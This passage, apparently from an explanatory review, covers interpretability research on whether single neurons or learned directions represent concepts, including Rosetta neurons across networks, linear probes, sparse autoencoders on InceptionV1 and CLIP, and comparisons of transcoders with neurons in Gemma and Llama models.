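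In language models, the effect of size depends on the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons matched programming languages and facts about people better in larger models, but the match for parts of speech and two-word terms hardly changed. For a few very simple features, the smallest models had the best match. The researchers suggest that large models can split a feature into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting on the internet. A test for "capital letters" would then find a worse match in the large model, even if each of its neurons were more precise.

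### Neurons that recur in separately trained networks

The largest study of the question is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which Dravid, Bahri and colleagues published in June 2026. It looks for Rosetta neurons, whose activation patterns recur in an independently trained network, so it doesn't require choosing concepts in advance. Two networks are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features by accident, so a neuron that appears in both probably reflects something in the data.

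To find matching neurons, the researchers ran the same inputs through two networks and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. For language models, the inputs were about 10 million tokens of text. For vision models, they compared a network that generates images with one that analyzes them, using 50,000 generated images.

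The rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce many meaningless pairs. If all the correlations were unrelated random numbers, about half the neurons would have a mutual best match. The researchers therefore shuffled the inputs of one network, so that its activations no longer belonged to the same tokens as the other's. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained. Untrained networks also produced few pairs, so the matches in trained networks must come mostly from shared responses to the same inputs.

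The number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed a power law in the number of neurons, N:

R = c × N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and the vision models went up to 5 billion parameters. If the exponent were 1, the share of neurons would stay the same as networks grew. With a smaller exponent, the number grows but the share shrinks, as the table shows for a network with ten times as many neurons.

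| Exponent | Number of Rosetta neurons | Their share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of the former share |
| 0.6 | 4 times as many | 40% of the former share |
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | 50% of the former share |

The number of neurons grows about fiftyfold from the smallest language models to the largest. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons grows only about tenfold, so their share of all neurons falls to a fifth of what it was.

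The growth was clear in the vision model family DINOv2, but its successor, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. DINOv3's training adds a constraint on the activations in the middle of the network, which the researchers think may reorganize its neurons. Rosetta neurons also appeared at many depths, with no consistent pattern across sizes, so this finding doesn't confirm the contrast between early and middle layers in Pythia.

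### Why the share might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model in which features compete for a limited capacity. They rank the features by importance, so that the feature of rank r has importance

w(r) ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature also has an isolation score, s(r). It compares how much of the variation in the feature's best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. A score of 9 means nine times as much, and a score of 0 means that no neuron is set aside for the feature. The network maximizes the total benefit of isolation within a budget that grows with the number of neurons:

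maximize Σ w(r) log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN

The logarithm makes the first bit of isolation worth the most. In the best allocation, every feature that receives any isolation would gain equally from a little more, so w(r) / (1 + s(r)) is the same for all of them. This gives

s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest. When we put this into the budget, r₀ turns out to grow roughly as N^(1/β). If a neuron recurs across networks whenever its feature's isolation exceeds some fixed threshold, the number of Rosetta neurons grows at the same rate.

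An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. If a network's cutoff is at rank 1,000, a network with ten times as many neurons would have its cutoff near rank 4,000. Isolation would rise from about 2 to 31 for the feature at rank 500, and from 0 to 9 for the feature at rank 1,000. So more features get a clean neuron, and features that already had one get a cleaner one. The features beyond the cutoff still share the remaining neurons.

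The model assumes that there are always more features than neurons, so it can't show that superposition is the cause. Nobody has measured β independently, and any exponent below 1 can be fitted by choosing a suitable β above 1. The researchers tested the model on simulated networks, but they built the predicted isolation scores into them. The test therefore confirms that the matching procedure would find such neurons, but it doesn't show that real networks divide their capacity this way. The prediction that Rosetta neurons become more selective is a better test because it doesn't follow from the count.

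### Selective neurons and a mixed remainder

The researchers found the predicted split in both kinds of network. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the similarities (the kurtosis minus 3). Excess kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. It rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

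For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate a neuron, with the active regions marked, and asked whether one visual feature explained all 20. In larger vision models, the share of "yes" answers was higher for Rosetta neurons and lower for the others.

Neither measure directly tests whether a neuron has one meaning. Kurtosis describes a neuron's effect on the output, and a neuron that promotes only a few tokens could still respond to several unrelated things. The vision measure relies on the images that activate a neuron most, as did the early claims about AlexNet. GPT-5.4 judged a smaller share of neurons to have one meaning when it saw more images, although the gap between the two groups remained. To check its judgments, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But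 the five correct images ranked just below the top 20 and the others came from the bottom half, so the test left out the moderate activations where a second meaning often appears. The researchers consider both measures suitable only for comparing groups of neurons.

We should also expect some difference between the groups because of how the researchers chose them, since neurons that mix features in a way peculiar to one network are unlikely to match neurons in another. But that can't easily explain why the difference grows with network size.

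If the split is real, it may explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. Suppose 10% of a small network's neurons are Rosetta neurons, and that 80% of these and 30% of the others are clear. Then 35% of all its neurons are clear. Now suppose that in a network with ten times as many neurons, only 4% are Rosetta neurons, and that 90% of these and 25% of the others are clear. The overall share falls to about 28%. These invented numbers show how a larger network can have many more clear neurons even though a randomly chosen one is less likely to be clear.

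### A JavaScript neuron

The researchers also tested a single Rosetta neuron as a detector. They chose one from the middle of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model because its top excerpts were JavaScript code. For comparison, they used the same rule to choose a second JavaScript neuron from the same layer, one that had no match in the other network.

They then took a collection of functions in six programming languages, with JavaScript making up about 6% of the text. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and selected from the top until they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript. They trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

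| Selection | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Comparison neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Each selection was as large as the JavaScript collection, so precision and recall are nearly equal. About 98% of the Rosetta neuron's selection was JavaScript, and the selection included about 98% of all the JavaScript. That is far better than the face neuron or the monarch neuron, even though JavaScript makes up only 6% of the whole collection.

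The task was easier in some ways. The researchers averaged the activation over each function, so a few false responses to single tokens would hardly matter. They also based the size of the selection on the true amount of JavaScript. The collection contains only code in six languages, so the result doesn't show whether the neuron stays inactive for ordinary prose or for a closely related language such as TypeScript.

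Labels based on a neuron's top excerpts can mislead. GPT-4-style labeling would give both neurons the label "JavaScript", yet the comparison neuron barely beat random selection, because it also fires for PHP and other code used on websites. The researchers tested only this one pair, so we don't know how many Rosetta neurons would do as well as the first.

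## Finding the concept as a combination of neurons

Even if no single neuron in a layer is active for nearly every dog and little else, some weighted combination of its neurons may be, as in the pentagon network. In a real network, nobody knows the right weights in advance. Researchers either fit them to labeled examples of one concept or train a second network to find many such combinations without labels.

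### A classifier trained on labeled dogs

The simplest method is a linear classifier, often called a probe. Researchers record a layer's activations, a, on many photographs and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

is close to 1 for dogs and close to 0 for everything else. The network under study doesn't change.

The classifier has to be accurate on new photographs, because with 512 neurons it has enough weights to fit almost any labels on 500 photographs, including random ones. It would almost certainly succeed if it used the last layer before the output of a network trained to identify breeds, because that network already computes the score for each of its 118 breeds as a weighted sum of the same activations.

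A classifier's success at detecting dogs shows that the layer contains enough information to tell dogs from other things, but doesn't show that the network uses this information as a concept. Suppose a layer has no neuron for dogs in general, but has one for each of 118 breeds that responds to every dog of that breed and nothing else. A classifier can find every dog by adding up these neurons with equal weights. But if later layers connect each neuron only to its own breed's score, the network itself never computes that sum.

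Removing the direction from the activations would show whether the network relies on it. If a beagle activates only the beagle neuron, at 1, removing the "dog" direction lowers all 118 breed neurons by 1/118, or less than 1%. The network's output would barely change, although the classifier could no longer detect dogs. If the network relied on a general dog direction, removing it should cause errors on dogs of every breed.

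### How a sparse autoencoder works

A classifier can find only concepts that somebody has labeled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because its task is to rebuild the layer's activations:

f = ReLU(E(a − b))

a′ = Df + b

The encoder, E, turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, f, most of them zero. Each number belongs to one direction, and the decoder, D, multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. Each item on the list is a learned feature. Training reduces

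L = |a − a′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the layer from few learned features, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers. For a layer of 512 neurons, a list eight times as long has 4,096 learned features, which leaves room for directions that share neurons.

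The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. A dog by itself gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71. If the list contained only the two neuron axes, rebuilding these activations would incur a penalty of (0.71 + 0.71)λ = 1.42λ. With the dog direction on the list, one learned feature at 1 rebuilds them with a penalty of λ. Both methods rebuild the activations exactly, so training favors the dog direction because its penalty is lower.

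In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They focused on a set of 4,096 learned features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater scored neurons and learned features on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater couldn't guess what it represented, while the median learned feature scored 12. The blind rating makes this large difference hard to attribute to wishful thinking. But neurons in a single small layer are unusually likely to be shared between concepts, so they were an easy baseline to beat.

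### The missing curve detectors

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 left gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as the set of neurons it covered. In the layer mixed3b, some learned features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations where no neuron did.

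The autoencoder also split some mixed neurons into several learned features. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation. It split another neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both.

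Gorton suspected that the third feature, the double curve, was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, as expected if this was right. The list of features therefore depends on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses. These are selected examples from early layers, and the evidence covers what activates the learned features but not whether later layers use them.

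*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that the learned features for curves each cover a narrow range of orientations, just as the neurons do, so no single feature detects all curves. It also reports that in a different kind of autoencoder, which learns blocks of several directions, one block covered every orientation.

As a simplified example of how that is possible, suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Projecting this pair onto a direction at angle φ gives cos(θ − φ), which is above 0.5 for only a third of all orientations. But the length of the pair, √(cos²θ + sin²θ), is 1 for every curve. So the layer can have a clean signal for "curve" even though no single neuron or direction does. Layers might represent a dog's head seen from different sides in the same way, though the experiment covered only curves.

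### Koalas and parrots in CLIP

For later layers, the best-measured example with animals comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained autoencoders on five layers of CLIP, using ImageNet photographs, and scored how similar the images that activate a unit are:

score = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

Here s is the similarity of images n and m according to a second network, and r is the product of their activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That must be a slip, because a feature that rarely fires could then never reach the scores they report.)

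One learned feature fires for parrots, while one of CLIP's original units fires for things as different as cellphones and rulers. A learned feature for close-up pictures of koalas scored 0.9. Learned features averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the length of the list, compared with about 0.01 for the original units.

The comparison is unfair to the original units. Most of them are numbers that CLIP's layers pass along without a ReLU, so nothing forces them to be zero on unrelated images. Suppose such a unit has a scaled activation of 1 for 50 koalas and 0.5 for 49,950 other photographs. Pairs of koalas make up 0.0004% of the total weight, so the unit scores about the same as a random pair of images. A learned feature with the same top 50 images and zeros elsewhere would score nearly 1. This probably explains why the original units all have nearly identical scores.

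People's judgments support the score, at least when it differs a lot between two units. In 1,000 comparisons, people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set they found more focused. They picked the higher-scoring unit in 56% of cases when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and in 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. But the score doesn't measure recall, so the koala feature could score high and still miss every koala that isn't in close-up.

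Limiting the autoencoder to fewer learned features per image raised the average score but made the rebuilt activations less accurate. When it could use only one feature per image, the average score was 0.37, and the rebuilt activations accounted for 31% of the variation in the originals. With 50 features per image, they accounted for 75%, but the average score fell to 0.07.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether a network responds to changes along these directions. They gave LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP, a blank white image and asked it for a love poem. When they raised the activation of a learned feature for pencils, the poem became about pencils. This is causal evidence that a linear classifier alone can't provide, although pushing activations far beyond their normal range may not show how the network ordinarily uses them.

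### Longer lists and missing beagles

Researchers can make the list of learned features as long as they like, but a longer list doesn't necessarily bring them closer to one unit per concept. A short list might have one feature for dogs, while a longer one might have separate features for poodles, beagles and terriers. This division into narrower features is called feature splitting. Each narrow feature then has low recall for dogs, just as each of the ten curve neurons has low recall for curves.

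A general feature can also remain but stop firing on inputs where a more specific feature fires, which researchers call absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a learned feature for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why a learned dog feature can miss some breeds. Suppose the network represents a beagle as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for dogs in general and one for what is special about beagles. With one learned feature for each, the penalty on a beagle is 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum rebuilds the same activations with a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a beagle feature that includes the general dog direction, and the dog feature stays at zero on beagles. If this happened for 40 of the 118 breeds,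 the dog feature's recall would fall to about 66%, even if the network had a perfect dog direction.

A linear classifier for dogs helps to detect absorption. If the classifier gives an image a high score but the dog feature is inactive, and another active feature points partly in the classifier's direction, that other feature has probably absorbed the dog feature.

One attempted remedy is a nested autoencoder, in which the first few learned features are trained to rebuild the activations as well as possible without the rest. These features should stay general because they have to cover all dogs, not just beagles, without help from later features. Pach and colleagues tried this on photographs of plants and animals, with feature groups sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each feature, they checked how closely related the species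 were in the 16 images that activated it most strongly. On a scale where 1 is the same kingdom and 5 the same family, the five groups averaged 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later features are somewhat more specific, but even the first three features are far more specific than kingdoms, so the learned hierarchy matches the biological one only loosely.

The list also changes from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an autoencoder from different random starting values often reproduces fewer than half of its learned features. Frequent features with a clear meaning are the most stable, so a dog feature in a network trained on ImageNet would be more likely to recur. For rarer concepts, finding a learned feature in one run is weak evidence that the network itself has such a unit.

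### Simple classifiers against learned features

If sparse autoencoders recover a network's real concepts, their learned features should be useful for detecting those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the autoencoders did no better in this test than ordinary linear classifiers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained on labels often outperform sparse autoencoders.

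The main defense of autoencoders is that such tests ignore their purpose, which is to find concepts that nobody thought to label. A linear classifier needs labels for the concept from the start. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend considering supervised methods when researchers already know which concept they want. That seems right, and it answers the practical question of which kind of method to use for dogs, because ImageNet has many labeled images of them. It doesn't settle whether the concepts that autoencoders find without labels are real. For image networks, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that learned features perform competitively on images unlike the training data, which is a weaker claim than outperforming the alternatives.

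Classification tests can also be too generous to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the learned features of transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that takes a layer's input and predicts its output. In eight comparisons across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families of language models, single neurons or small groups of them detected concepts at least as well as learned features did. The exception was two-word phrases. The researchers therefore tested 1,500 more of these, and neurons still did well, with an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the chance that a random example of the phrase activates the unit more than a random piece of other text does.)

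They then looked at the text that activates each chosen unit most. For 75.6% of the phrases, the learned feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons.

Both results can be true because the phrase is rare. An AUC of 0.988 means about 1.2% of other text outranks a typical example of the phrase. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, that is about 1,200 false responses for each correct one. AlexNet's monarch neuron had the same problem.

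### Back to the neurons

The same study gives the best evidence so far that many learned features closely match single neurons rather than forming new combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a learned feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder weights both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. Neuron activations in these models can be positive or negative, so the researchers treat each sign as a separate unit. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features accounted for 58% to 83% of all learned-feature activations. Early layers had few neuron features.

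The table compares pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. It shows how many learned features in one had a close match in the other, and how many of those were neuron features.

| Length of the list | Recur in the other run | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the list about 30 times as long only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features, and in most cases more than half of the stable features were neurons. Many of the other stable features had barely moved from their random starting directions during training, at least with one of the two training methods. So it is doubtful that a longer list keeps uncovering concepts the network really has.

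The neurons are still not monosemantic, however. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, but the neurons were noticeably harder to interpret when the test included weaker activations. Gemma 3 had no dedicated neuron for the color red in the layer examined. Three neurons with mixed meanings responded to red, and learned features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner signal. Dogs in InceptionV1 may well be more like "red" than like the neuron features, since there are many known dog neurons and each covers only part of the concept, but nobody seems to have made this comparison.

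Another approach still describes individual neurons but allows each one to have several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to divide a neuron's activations into separate meanings and describe each one. Its descriptions predicted activations better than single-pass descriptions did. A neuron like 4e:55 would have one description for cats and another for cars.

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for one task. They gave Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, sentences such as "The parents…" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole preference, and learned features needed at least as many units for the same result. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse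 partly because they used the layer's output, where the activations are already mixed together and about 100 times as many units are needed.

But a neuron can still have several meanings even when a task depends on only a few neurons. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could be essential to a small circuit for recognizing cats, and a test without cars would never reveal that it also responds to car fronts. There can also still be many neurons to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions.

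In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1, noted which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that were influential together unusually often. To count as explaining a prediction, a group had to pass two main tests on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact.

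One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". When the researchers removed it, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". None of the supposed object neurons in AlexNet came close to that precision. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. The other 90% may depend on computations spread over many more neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

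The six neurons mostly contribute redundant evidence. Removing any one of them has almost no effect on predictions, which change substantially only when several are removed.
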